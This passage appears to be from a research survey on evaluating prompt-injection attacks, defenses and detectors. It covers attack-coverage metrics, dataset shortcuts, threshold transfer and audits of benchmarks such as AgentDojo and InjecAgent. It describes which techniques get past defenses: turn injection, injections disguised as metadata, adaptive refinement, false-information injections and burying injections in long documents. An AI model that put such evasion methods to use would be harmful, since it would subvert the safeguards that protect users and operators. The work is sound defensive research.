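AutoPI's lead in coverage, 31 techniques to PIMiner's 22, is less solid than it appears. With equal samples of 98 successes, the lead shrinks to 2.5 techniques, so several of AutoPI's additional techniques must appear in only a few successes. PIMiner leads on IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios that includes coding and computer use. Among eight successes from each attacker, PIMiner's use an average of 16.9 techniques and AutoPI's use 8.8, mainly because each of PIMiner's injections combines about five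 techniques.

Against Claude Haiku 5.5, which resisted nearly every attack, *AutoPI* reports class coverage up to 400% higher than that of its rivals. The 400% figure compares AutoPI's six successes, which cover five classes, with a rival's four, which cover one. The fixed template, a single text that combines several techniques, covers three classes, more than PIMiner's successes do.

*AutoPI* compares defenses once, using only ASR. For each scenario that AutoPI had broken, Damianakis and Psounis replayed one successful injection against the same model with Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, which restrict what an agent may do. On the 351 scenarios that all three support, the injections succeeded again 7.7% of the time with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE, or about 27, 9 and 29 injections. These rates are lower bounds because AutoPI did not adapt its attacks to the defenses. Without a breakdown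 by technique, a developer cannot tell whether each defense has one remaining weakness or many. The defenses also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

### Leaving out the weakest class

The main argument for coverage in *AutoPI* concerns the worst case. Let R be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacker who may use only one class of techniques. Then

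lowest R among the tested classes ≥ lowest R among all classes.

If a model's robustness R is 0.9 for social engineering, 0.8 for obfuscation and 0.4 for structural spoofing, a test without structural spoofing will report a worst case of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The measured worst case equals the true one only if the test includes the weakest class or another that is just as weak. Since an attacker needs only one technique that works, a test that omits all such classes overstates robustness, however thoroughly it covers the others.

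*AutoPI* supports this with a result it attributes to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in 36% of the same scenarios. The restriction therefore raised the ASR, measured as the share of scenarios broken, from 40% to 64%.

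A general attacker can also use turn injection, but if its attempts are limited, it may use them on weaker ideas. The 60% therefore depends on the search as well as on the model. A tester who ran both attackers and counted a scenario as safe only if neither broke it would report at most 36% as safe. Because an adaptive search can miss much of what a single technique can do, a test may include a class of attacks and still greatly underestimate how effective they are.

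The argument applies only to claims about the worst case. An omitted class that no attacker uses, for example, doesn't affect a detector's recall in deployment. Technique coverage doesn't measure the worst case either, because, like an archive, it gives equal weight to every technique that works, however rarely. Damianakis and Psounis present the worst-case formula as an illustration and use coverage as a practical substitute.

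The researchers also warn that their figures do not estimate real-world risk. AutoPI receives the user's exact task, sees how the agent responds to each injection and can try hundreds of times per scenario. A real attacker rarely knows so much about the target, and every failed attempt risks discovery. But the real risk could also exceed these figures, because other attackers may use methods that AutoPI does not, such as choosing where to place the injection.

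### How finely to divide the list

A coverage figure, like an equal-weight average, depends on how the attack types are divided. In AutoPI, the successes of the full search against Qwen3.6-35B cover 100% of the classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques. The same injections could therefore be reported as showing that every kind of attack works or that about four in ten kinds never worked. The second description would also be misleading because the search stopped at the first success in each scenario, which left many sub-techniques largely untested.

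In this experiment, the rankings change less than the percentages. AutoPI's full search leads at the technique and sub-technique levels and ties with PIMiner and Climbing the Hill at the class level. But rankings are not guaranteed to be this stable. Suppose one technique has eight sub-techniques, two others have one each, and all ten sub-techniques work against an unprotected model. Defense P stops seven of the first technique's eight sub-techniques, and Defense Q stops the other two techniques.

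| | Sub-techniques that still work, of 10 | Techniques that still work, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense P | 3 | 3 |
| Defense Q | 8 | 1 |

P looks better when measured by sub-techniques, and Q looks better when measured by techniques. The results for *ASPIRE* show a milder case. MELON leads by unique vulnerabilities and PIGuard leads by exploited tools, but no defense leads by methods.

PIAtlas also divides its classes unevenly. Social engineering accounts for 24% of the sub-techniques and structural spoofing for 11%. If every sub-technique worked before a defense was added, stopping all social engineering would lower sub-technique coverage by more than twice as much as stopping all structural spoofing, even though structural spoofing includes the technique that did so well against Gemini 3.8 Flash. But social engineering isn't necessarily twice as common or dangerous, because the number of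 sub-techniques mostly reflects how many variants people have described so far.

Fixing the list of attack categories before the test prevents the most obvious manipulation, and publishing the list lets others repeat the count. A fixed list makes comparisons consistent, but it may still divide the attacks in the wrong way. Reporting coverage at every level of detail at least shows when a ranking depends on the level chosen.

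A developer choosing between defenses would learn more from a separate ASR for each class, measured with an attacker restricted to that class and free to adapt to each defense. Splitting social engineering into more classes would change any total but not the result for structural spoofing. Testing this way takes more attempts because each class needs its own search against each defense. If each of the six classes got AutoPI's budget of 529 attempts per scenario, one defense would need up to 3,174 attempts per scenario.

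## Tests of detectors on datasets they were not trained on

High recall for every class of attack can still mislead if the detector was trained on data from the same sources as the test data. Developers commonly pool several public datasets, train on a random part of the pool and test on the rest. No test input appears in training, but most closely resemble training inputs that have the same format, authors and often label. A detector can then score well by recognizing which source an input came from.

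### How a random split rewards recognizing the source

Suppose a dataset consists of office emails, all benign, and jailbreaks from an online forum. A detector could separate the two perfectly by looking for a subject line. A random split would put both kinds of text in the test set, so the detector would have perfect recall and no false positives there. But it would miss every injection hidden in an email. The subject line is a shortcut, a feature that separates attacks from benign inputs in one dataset but has nothing to do with whether an input is an attack.

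Real pools of datasets have the same weakness. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 inputs in total, 47% of them attacks. If two closely related datasets count as one, six contain only attacks, five contain only benign inputs and six contain both. Giving every input its dataset's more common label would be correct about 90% of the time. A simple classifier also identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of inputs, compared with 5.6% expected from random guessing.

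### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

The remedy is to test the detector on a dataset that contributed nothing to its training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing does this for every dataset in turn:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train the detector on all the others.
3. Test it on the missing dataset without adjusting the detector or its threshold.
4. Train a new detector for the next dataset, and continue until each dataset has been set aside once.
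5. Report the result for each dataset and for all the predictions together, and compare them with the results of a random split.

A detector's accuracy on a dataset left out of training is its recall if the dataset contains only attacks, and one minus its false-positive rate if it contains only benign inputs. The datasets must not share texts, or the detector will have been trained on part of the test. Fomin found that 10.5% of the inputs had an exact copy in another dataset. All the copies were benign prompts, so they probably slightly inflated the detectors' accuracy on unseen benign data.

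### Results on 18 datasets

Fomin's detectors are linear classifiers applied to a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. Fomin compared leave-one-dataset-out testing with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled data at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen benign input.

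| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points between cross-validation and unseen datasets, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. With Llama, the detector ranks about 0.4% of pairs wrongly in cross-validation and 8.8% on unseen datasets, about 22 times as many.

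Six datasets come with an official test set, which allows a comparison of accuracy for each of them. These are the figures for Llama:

| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Dataset left out | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
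| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little. Four of the six datasets, including the one with the largest gap, contain both attacks and benign inputs. The detector cannot label an input from these four just by recognizing which dataset it came from, so it must also have learned differences between that dataset's attacks and benign inputs that do not hold elsewhere.

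An attack's category did not reliably predict the detector's recall. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but recall was 90.8% on one and 42.8% on the other. For some datasets, the language model mattered just as much. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool responses, recall was 98.9% with Llama and zero with the smallest Qwen model.

Shortcuts are only one possible reason for these gaps. The held-out dataset may contain a technique that the others lack, or its creators may have defined attacks differently. For example, Fomin's pool counts plain harmful requests as attacks, along with injections. The overall AUC also mixes scores from many separately trained detectors, and it falls if the detectors use different scales, even when each one ranks the examples in its held-out dataset well.

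### Looking for shortcuts inside the detector

To find shortcuts directly, Fomin translated the activations into a much larger set of features, each meant to represent one concept. A detector gives each feature a weight. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the detector trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing, then

retention = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i.

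A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.2. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts with Llama and 44% with Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7.

Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but the feature may still be related to attacks. If only one dataset contains encoded instructions, a feature that responds to encoding will also lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out. Removing all 14 of Llama's supposed shortcuts barely changed the average AUC on unseen datasets that contain both labels (from 0.867 to 0.866), because other features compensated for the loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

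Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training the detector against a second classifier that predicts which dataset an example came from, didn't close the gap either. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. The 1.75-point loss came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, which raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

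### Splitting by seed family and changing the format

*PIDS-Bench* uses a less drastic split. A seed family consists of one original example and every paraphrase or disguised version made from it. The whole family goes into either the training set or the test set, so a detector can't raise its score by recognizing a reworded copy of a training attack. Different families can still share a source or a generator. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased attacks of two rare types, and the best detector reached an F1 of 0.997 on generated text, compared with 0.983 on text from existing datasets.

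The benchmark therefore adds five stress sets. One balances the types of attack, and another contains attacks disguised with altered characters. The other three consist of benign prompts about security topics, inputs from four specialist fields, and inputs in unusual formats.

On the ordinary test, the best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of benign inputs. It flagged 38% of the benign security prompts, a problem the ordinary test did not show. These prompts are designed to resemble attacks, so 38% is not an estimate for everyday traffic.

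Two other detectors did poorly in some of the specialist fields. DistilBERT, a smaller model, caught only 43.5% of attacks in the code set while flagging 2.9% of its benign inputs. A detector based on word frequencies caught 91.6% of those attacks but flagged 25.2% of benign legal texts. DistilBERT flagged a similar share of the legal texts, 25.4% on average, though its rate varied widely between training runs. The missed attacks would matter to a company that filters code and the false alarms to a law firm, but an average over the four fields would hide both.

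Formatting had the largest effect. *PIDS-Bench* presents the same 333 benign prompts in three formats. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them inside structured data, 79.6% when surrounded by other text, and 91.8% after a prefix that looked like a system instruction. The prompts came from the security set, so many were already hard to classify. The prefix may also have changed the meaning of some prompts, and no independent annotator checked for this. Even so, the detector responded strongly to what was around the original words.

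### What a detector could memorize from generated data

Synthetic data can contain unintended shortcuts. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used one language model to write 12,536 records of agents carrying out tasks, some with injections, and then checked the records for repetition.

Of the 7,036 tool outputs that contained an injection, 99.7% were unique, which made them very diverse by one common measure. But 28.9% of the outputs named the same made-up internet domain as the place to send data, so a detector could catch many attacks by memorizing one string. The benign records written to look suspicious were also repetitive. Of these, 75.3% mentioned the sum of $5,000 and 75.9% mentioned an audit address at the user's own company, and a detector could learn to treat both as signs of safety. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute the repetition to the single worked example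 in each set of instructions and to the generator's tendency to reuse patterns.

A larger shortcut came from how the generation jobs ran. Each record has a fictional user with an employer and contacts. In four of the five domains, jobs that started at the same time created separate pools of users, so most users appeared in only one category of record. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a predictor that looked up the user in the training data and guessed that user's most common category, without reading what the agent did. It was right about whether a record contained a successful attack 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always giving the more common answer. In the email domain, where all categories shared the same users, its accuracy was 47.7%.

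They recommend replacing names and addresses with placeholders that keep the relationships between them, or splitting the data so that no user appears in both the training and test sets. Masking the repeated domain and sums would remove the other obvious clues. Each of these fixes works only for a pattern that someone has found. The lookup shows which patterns a detector could exploit, but not how much any trained detector relies on them.

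Detectors may also rely on the generator's writing style. In *PIDS-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini rewrote every benign training prompt taken from public datasets, while about half of the attacks came from existing collections. A detector might therefore learn to associate that model's style with safety and become more likely to flag ordinary human writing. *PIDS-Bench* does not test this explanation, but the explanation would be consistent with the detectors' tendency to flag benign prompts from public chat logs.

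### Thresholds that do not carry over

A detector can fail on new data because it ranks attacks below benign inputs, or because it ranks them correctly but its threshold is in the wrong place, which is easier to fix.

*Confidently Wrong* separates the two by setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign inputs in a set of direct prompts, then using that threshold unchanged on other data. It tests three released classifiers and a general-purpose Qwen model instructed to act as a detector. The table gives the share of attacks missed. In the last column, the injected instruction changes the model's task without asking for anything harmful.

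| Detector | Direct prompts | Jailbreaks | Harmful text in documents | Task changes in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% |

In the last column, Qwen had an AUC of 0.909 and flagged only 0.1% of benign documents. It could tell most of the attacks from benign documents, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of them. ProtectAI had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, so no threshold would have helped. Its scores also depended on the surrounding text. The same instructions averaged 0.60 within meaningless padding and 0.007 within a coherent document of the same length.

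The main claim of *Confidently Wrong* is that when the detectors miss an attack, they give it, on average, at least a 99% probability of being benign. Much of this follows from the thresholds. ProtectAI's threshold was 0.028, so any attack it missed had been given more than a 97.2% probability of being benign.

A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the inputs that it scores at 0.3 are attacks. On harmful text in documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model had a calibration error of 0.062. A detector that scored every document at zero would have had an error of about 0.072, because only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks. For the attacks alone, the average gap between the model's score and the correct answer was 0.907. An operator who treats a low score as proof of safety would therefore be badly misled, even though the overall calibration error is low.

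Thresholds also fail to carry over between kinds of benign input. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals. One of them, MTK, compares each prompt with stored examples of harmless and harmful prompts. With its threshold set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model. Part of the reason may be that MTK's stored harmless examples included Dolly prompts, which made other Dolly prompts look especially safe.

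Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought false positives back to about 5%. Recall fell because the original threshold had flagged far more real users than intended. Averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks, it dropped from 96.5% to 57.0% with Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% with Llama 3.

Detectors missed almost all attacks from some families. One kind of jailbreak adds an optimized ending to the prompt. With Llama 3, MTK's AUC for this family was 0.918, but its recall was 0.2%, because nearly all of the attacks scored just below the threshold. With Llama 2, recall for the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Reporting only AUC would hide both results. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false positives, none of the four detectors that use internal signals averaged more than 41.6% recall with any of the models.

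### Which unseen dataset resembles real use

All these tests show that a detector's score on one dataset may not hold on another, but they can't establish which dataset is closest to what a particular company will receive. With Llama, average recall on Fomin's six attack-only datasets is 73.2% if each dataset counts equally and 75.4% if each input does, but neither weighting is based on real use.

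The ranking of detectors can also change between test sets. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested detectors on three datasets that they had not used for training, model selection or threshold tuning. Fine-tuned language models did best on the broadest of the three. On the set whose benign prompts imitate attacks, a simple detector based on word frequencies was unexpectedly competitive.

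An unseen dataset can also be too easy. In two of the three test sets that Akinrele and Gowda used, the attacks come from one source and the benign prompts from another, so a detector could still benefit from a difference in style if it had learned a similar one in training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing has the same limit. If language models wrote the attacks in every dataset and people wrote the benign inputs, machine-written prose would be a reliable clue even in the held-out dataset. A detector that relied on this clue would score well but fail against human attackers. Fomin acknowledges that leave-one-dataset-out testing understates the gap to deployment when datasets share a methodology, and that unrepresentative datasets can push the result in either direction.

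Real chat logs are a better guide to false positives, at least for a chatbot. Tehabsim and colleagues used two such logs, and thresholds set on one transferred to the other better than thresholds set on Dolly did. But developers can learn little from chat logs about the webpages or tool outputs that an agent will read, and benchmarks for agents can also give misleading results because of flawed metrics and weak attacks.

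### Whether more varied training data removes shortcuts

More data helps if it breaks the link between an irrelevant feature and the label. In the example with emails and jailbreaks, the developer needs to add both malicious emails and benign inputs that are not emails. If the developer added only malicious emails, an email would be equally likely to be benign or an attack, but every other input would still be an attack. If all the new malicious emails follow one template, that template becomes another shortcut.

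In Fomin's results, related training data helped the detector in one case and hurt it in another. A detector trained without AdvBench could still learn about harmful requests from HarmBench, and vice versa. Leaving out both lowered average recall on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. But accuracy on the set of email injections rose by 9.9 points when the two other injection datasets were left out of training along with it.

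*PIDS-Bench* tested a more targeted addition, 419 benign prompts containing security language of the kind detectors wrongly flag. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on similar handwritten prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on security-related prompts from public datasets it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 did not consistently change the rate on the public prompts. The detector had apparently learned to recognize the new prompts' style without learning that discussing an attack is harmless. Examples that match the public prompts might work better, but *PIDS-Bench* did not test them.

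Adding a missing kind of attack to a detector's stored examples can also reduce recall on other kinds. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored harmful examples with prompts resembling jailbreaks with optimized endings, and reset the threshold each time to allow 5% false positives. With Llama 3, recall for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, recall for that family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary harmful prompts lowered that average only to 41.7%, so most of the loss came from the kind of example added.

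Like the comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer, these experiments don't isolate the effect of variety. They suggest that adding attacks from a new generator, without benign inputs in the same format and style, may give a detector one more source to recognize. Some newer collections take a more direct approach and pair each attack with a harmless version of the same page, so that the page's source and format no longer reveal the label.

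## Audits of benchmarks that misjudged defenses

Testing a detector on an unfamiliar dataset can reveal that it depends on a shortcut. Other faults are harder to notice because they lie in the benchmark itself: where it places the attacks, what it counts as success, or how realistic its ordinary traffic is. Finding them requires reading individual test cases. Researchers who did so found that some faults made defenses look better than they were and others made them look worse. They also found that more varied attacks would have exposed only some of these faults.

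### A simple filter and four benchmarks

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a filter called the Sanitizer, a language model with a short prompt. It receives the user's task and whatever a tool has returned, such as an email or a bill. It removes any instructions to the agent that are unrelated to the task and passes on the rest. The researchers used the same prompt everywhere and did no training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a share of attacked tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

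| Benchmark | No defense | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% |

The researchers claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, but their own result on Agent Security Bench contradicts this. The result is still remarkable for one prompt. τ-bench consists of conversational tasks and has no attacks, so the researchers added some that try to steal data. They found serious faults in the other three benchmarks.

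In AgentDojo, some injections replace information that the agent needs. One user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has overwritten the items and amounts, so no agent could complete the task, even if it resisted the attack. Some checks are also too strict. When a user asks the agent to send someone a summary, the benchmark requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails.

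Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the injections and rewrote the checks. Under one of AgentDojo's standard attacks, this raised the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed from 60.9% to 72.2%, while the ASR stayed at 34%. With the Sanitizer, the agent completed 68.0% of attacked tasks on the original benchmark, 7 percentage points more than without it. On the repaired benchmark, the lead was only 0.4 points. The original benchmark exaggerated this benefit of the Sanitizer, probably because an agent that obeyed both the user and the attacker often failed the strict checks. More varied attacks would not have revealed the problem, because a new injection in the same place would overwrite the same bill, and the same check would score the result.

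Agent Security Bench made agents look more vulnerable than they were. The agent selects tools for each step of a task, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses a tool that the attacker controls. But the benchmark adds the attacker's tool to the selection even when the agent did not choose it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from the full set, which still included the attackers' tools, the attack success rate without any defense fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. That was lower than the rate for an agent protected by the Sanitizer on the original benchmark. The researchers attribute the Sanitizer's remaining failures to attack tools that do nothing harmful or return harmless-looking output, which leaves the filter nothing to remove. These faults made the defense look weaker, and adding more attacks to the benchmark would not have fixed them.

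The benchmark also measures usefulness badly. It checks whether the agent called a fixed set of tools, but not the inputs or order of the calls. A Llama 3.3 model scored 100% by calling every available tool at every step.

InjecAgent does not measure usefulness, so a detector that blocked everything would get a perfect score. ProtectAI's classifier stopped all of InjecAgent's "enhanced" attacks and every attack on τ-bench. But τ-bench also measures whether the agent finishes its work, and with the classifier in place, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 51.7% to 6.9%.

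The Sanitizer has a similar but smaller drawback. With no attack present, it lowered GPT-4o's completion rate on AgentDojo from 83% to 74% in one set of results and to 68% in another.

### Attacks that were too easy to recognize

InjecAgent's enhanced attacks add an emphatic demand to ignore earlier instructions, but they succeeded only 3.8% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o, compared with 8.3% for the basic attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suspect that the demand makes the attack more obvious to recent models. A defense that stops many such attacks can still be weak.

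They tested this on AgentDojo's Slack suite with three stages of attack, each run only on the cases that earlier stages had failed to break. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack. The second used seven new templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy metadata. In the third, a language model revised its injections over ten rounds, using feedback from the defense. The defenses compared included PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find injected text and then deletes it. The table gives the share of cases that each stage broke.

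| Defense | Existing attack | New templates | Adaptive attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

The existing attack missed a serious weakness in PromptArmor that the varied templates exposed. A static test that included those templates would have found nearly all of PromptArmor's failures. The templates revealed less about the Sanitizer, because more than half of the successful attacks on it came from the adaptive stage. The same researchers proposed the Sanitizer and wrote the templates, so its lead over PromptArmor is weaker evidence than the rise in both defenses' attack success rates.

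### The same defenses on other benchmarks

A defense's result can also depend on which benchmark its developers chose. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran eight defenses on six existing benchmarks and on 13 sets of test cases that they built from public datasets. The table gives the ASR for five of the defenses on five of the existing benchmarks.

| Defense | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP | SEP |
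|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 42% | 40% | 37% | 72% |
| PISanitizer | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% | 3% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 6% | 1% | 37% | 69% |
| DataSentinel | 2% | 32% | 39% | 25% | 29% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who tested only on InjecAgent would conclude that all five defenses work about equally well. But on AgentDyn, DataSentinel makes almost no difference. PromptArmor stops nearly every attack on AgentDyn but hardly any on SEP, a benchmark of general text tasks. PromptArmor also reduced the share of tasks the AgentDyn agent completed from 56% without a defense to 6%.

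Some of this variation may come from the models, because Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a small Llama model on InjecAgent and a small Qwen model on SEP. Their own test sets keep the model and the attack template the same and vary the documents. When the injection was in a short passage from a question-answering dataset, the ASR was 0% with both PromptGuard and PIGuard. When it was in a long government report, the ASR was 83% with PromptGuard and 72% with PIGuard. Without a defense, the ASR was 97% for the passages and 89% for the reports, so the reports were not easier to attack. The detectors may have missed the injection in the reports because it makes up a much smaller part of a long document.

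A test on short passages would miss this failure no matter how many attack techniques it covered. A test can expose it only if the attacks appear in different places, as they do in ASPIRE but not in AutoPI.

Geng and colleagues also tried injections that contain no instruction, only false information, on an assistant that answers questions from documents. These injections succeeded on 81% of questions, both with PIGuard and without a defense. With PIGuard, the ordinary attack template succeeded on 23% of the same questions. A generator that only writes new instructions will never produce the false-information attack, so extra variety would help only if the list of attack types included it.

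### The older record in network security

Researchers in network intrusion detection faced many of these problems two decades earlier. Their detectors flag malicious connections in computer traffic. Privacy and labeling are obstacles in this field too, so most public test data comes from simulations.

DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran the best-known early tests in 1998 and 1999. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes five weeks of traffic from a simulated small government site, with more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack. The detectors raised fewer than ten false alarms a day.

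In *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the evaluation's simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server. They found quirks in the simulation that could let a detector recognize new attacks with an artificially low false alarm rate. When they mixed real traffic into the test, five detectors found fewer attacks, but the detections they did make had more plausible explanations.

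Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) note in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* that the simulated background traffic contained no damaged or unusual packets. A detector that treats every oddity as an attack does well on such data, but it would raise constant false alarms on a real network. The lack of variety in the benign traffic made the defense look better than it was, and adding another attack type to the existing 58 would not have exposed the problem.

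Later datasets had similar faults. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) examined seven widely used datasets, most released between 2012 and 2019, and found warning signs of bad design in all of them. These signs included attacks on closed ports, labels that leak through the features, and millions of near-duplicate connections. In one class of attacks in the CTU-13 dataset, 99.9% of the records were malformed. By Flood's measure of complexity, the data was also simpler than MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that image-recognition researchers consider an easy test.

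Flood then checked how these faults affected published results. In CIC IDS 2017, every denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a server, targets the same default webpage. In about 97% of these attacks, the server sent back close to 11,595 bytes, an amount that does not occur in the benign traffic. LUCID, a neural network that reads up to 100 values per connection, had an F1 of 0.997 on this data. Flood matched it with a simple model that used three values. The dataset made a hard problem look solved and gave no evidence that LUCID's complexity was useful. More diversity would have helped here if it had covered the targets and network conditions as well as the tools.

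The UNSW NB15 dataset appears more varied because it has nine classes of attack, but some of them overlap. One team used it to test whether a detector could learn an unfamiliar class from 100 examples. Flood found that the three most common combinations of packet counts in the "Exploits" class also accounted for 40% of the "Shellcode" and "Reconnaissance" classes, and many of these connections looked essentially identical. The detector had therefore already seen much of the supposedly new attack under another label. Counting classes would not have revealed the overlap, and distance scores can similarly miss repeated techniques in prompt injections.

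The same dataset also produced a misleading evaluation of an attack. Two features, the network protocol and a counter that limits how far a packet travels, separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood compared a published evasion method with a trivial one that adjusts features of this kind. The trivial method succeeded every time. The published method always evaded the neural network it was built for, but succeeded only 79% of the time on other neural networks and 17% on decision trees. Any comparison of evasion methods on this data mostly measures whether they find the two features.

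Bot-IoT has too few benign examples. According to Flood, only about 1,000 of its 72 million connections are benign, and the dataset's creators reported that an ordinary neural network reached a perfect F1. A detector that flagged every connection would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.99999, so its F1 would also round to 1, even though its false-positive rate would be 100%. Adding more types of attack would make the imbalance worse.

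Faults in test data can become accepted design rules. In the 1990s, a leading detector called stide looked for unusual sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Researchers found that it had to examine at least six calls at a time, but nobody knew why. Flood recounts how a later study traced this minimum to the test data, where the shortest sequence that revealed every intrusion happened to be six calls long, so the number was no guide to detecting intrusions elsewhere.

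### Training on unrealistic attacks

An unrealistic attack makes a poor test, but it may still be useful for training. Dyrmishi (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Security*, tested this in three fields, each time training one copy of a model on easy-to-generate, unrealistic attacks and another on realistic ones, then testing both on realistic attacks.

The unrealistic text attacks misspelled words, while the realistic ones substituted synonyms. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), a standard method called PGD altered the numbers describing a connection without checking whether real traffic could produce them. A realistic method called FENCE kept the numbers consistent. For malware, the realistic method, AIMED, edited the program file itself and confirmed that it still ran. It took about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD.

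The table shows the share of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly. The text tests used attacks from a synonym-replacement method that neither copy had trained on.

| Test | No attack training | Unrealistic attacks | Realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| Text: news | 32% | 40% | 46% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
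| Malware (PGD) | 76% | 77% | 95% |

Unrealistic attacks gave complete protection for botnets, between about a third and a little over half of the possible gain for text, and almost nothing for malware. Dyrmishi generated four times as many unrealistic examples for text and malware, but the results did not improve. Two other generators of unrealistic malware examples did no better than PGD. Dyrmishi did not combine them, so it is unknown whether a mixture would have worked.

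Whether the examples obeyed the rules of their field did not predict whether they were useful. None of PGD's botnet examples satisfied basic consistency rules for network traffic, yet they protected the model completely. Examples from one of the malware generators satisfied all the rules Dyrmishi checked, but training on them slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

It mattered whether the two kinds of attack changed the model's input in the same way. Dyrmishi measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity averaged between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets, about 0.9 for text and only 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, both kinds of attack made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one port. The realistic malware attacks were also much farther from the original files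 than the unrealistic ones.

The perfect botnet scores warrant some caution. The data comes from CTU-13, the dataset in which Flood found the malformed records. A detector that depends heavily on one feature may also be unusually easy to repair. Dyrmishi tested the botnet and malware models only against the realistic method used to train the comparison copy, and used one type of model in each field.

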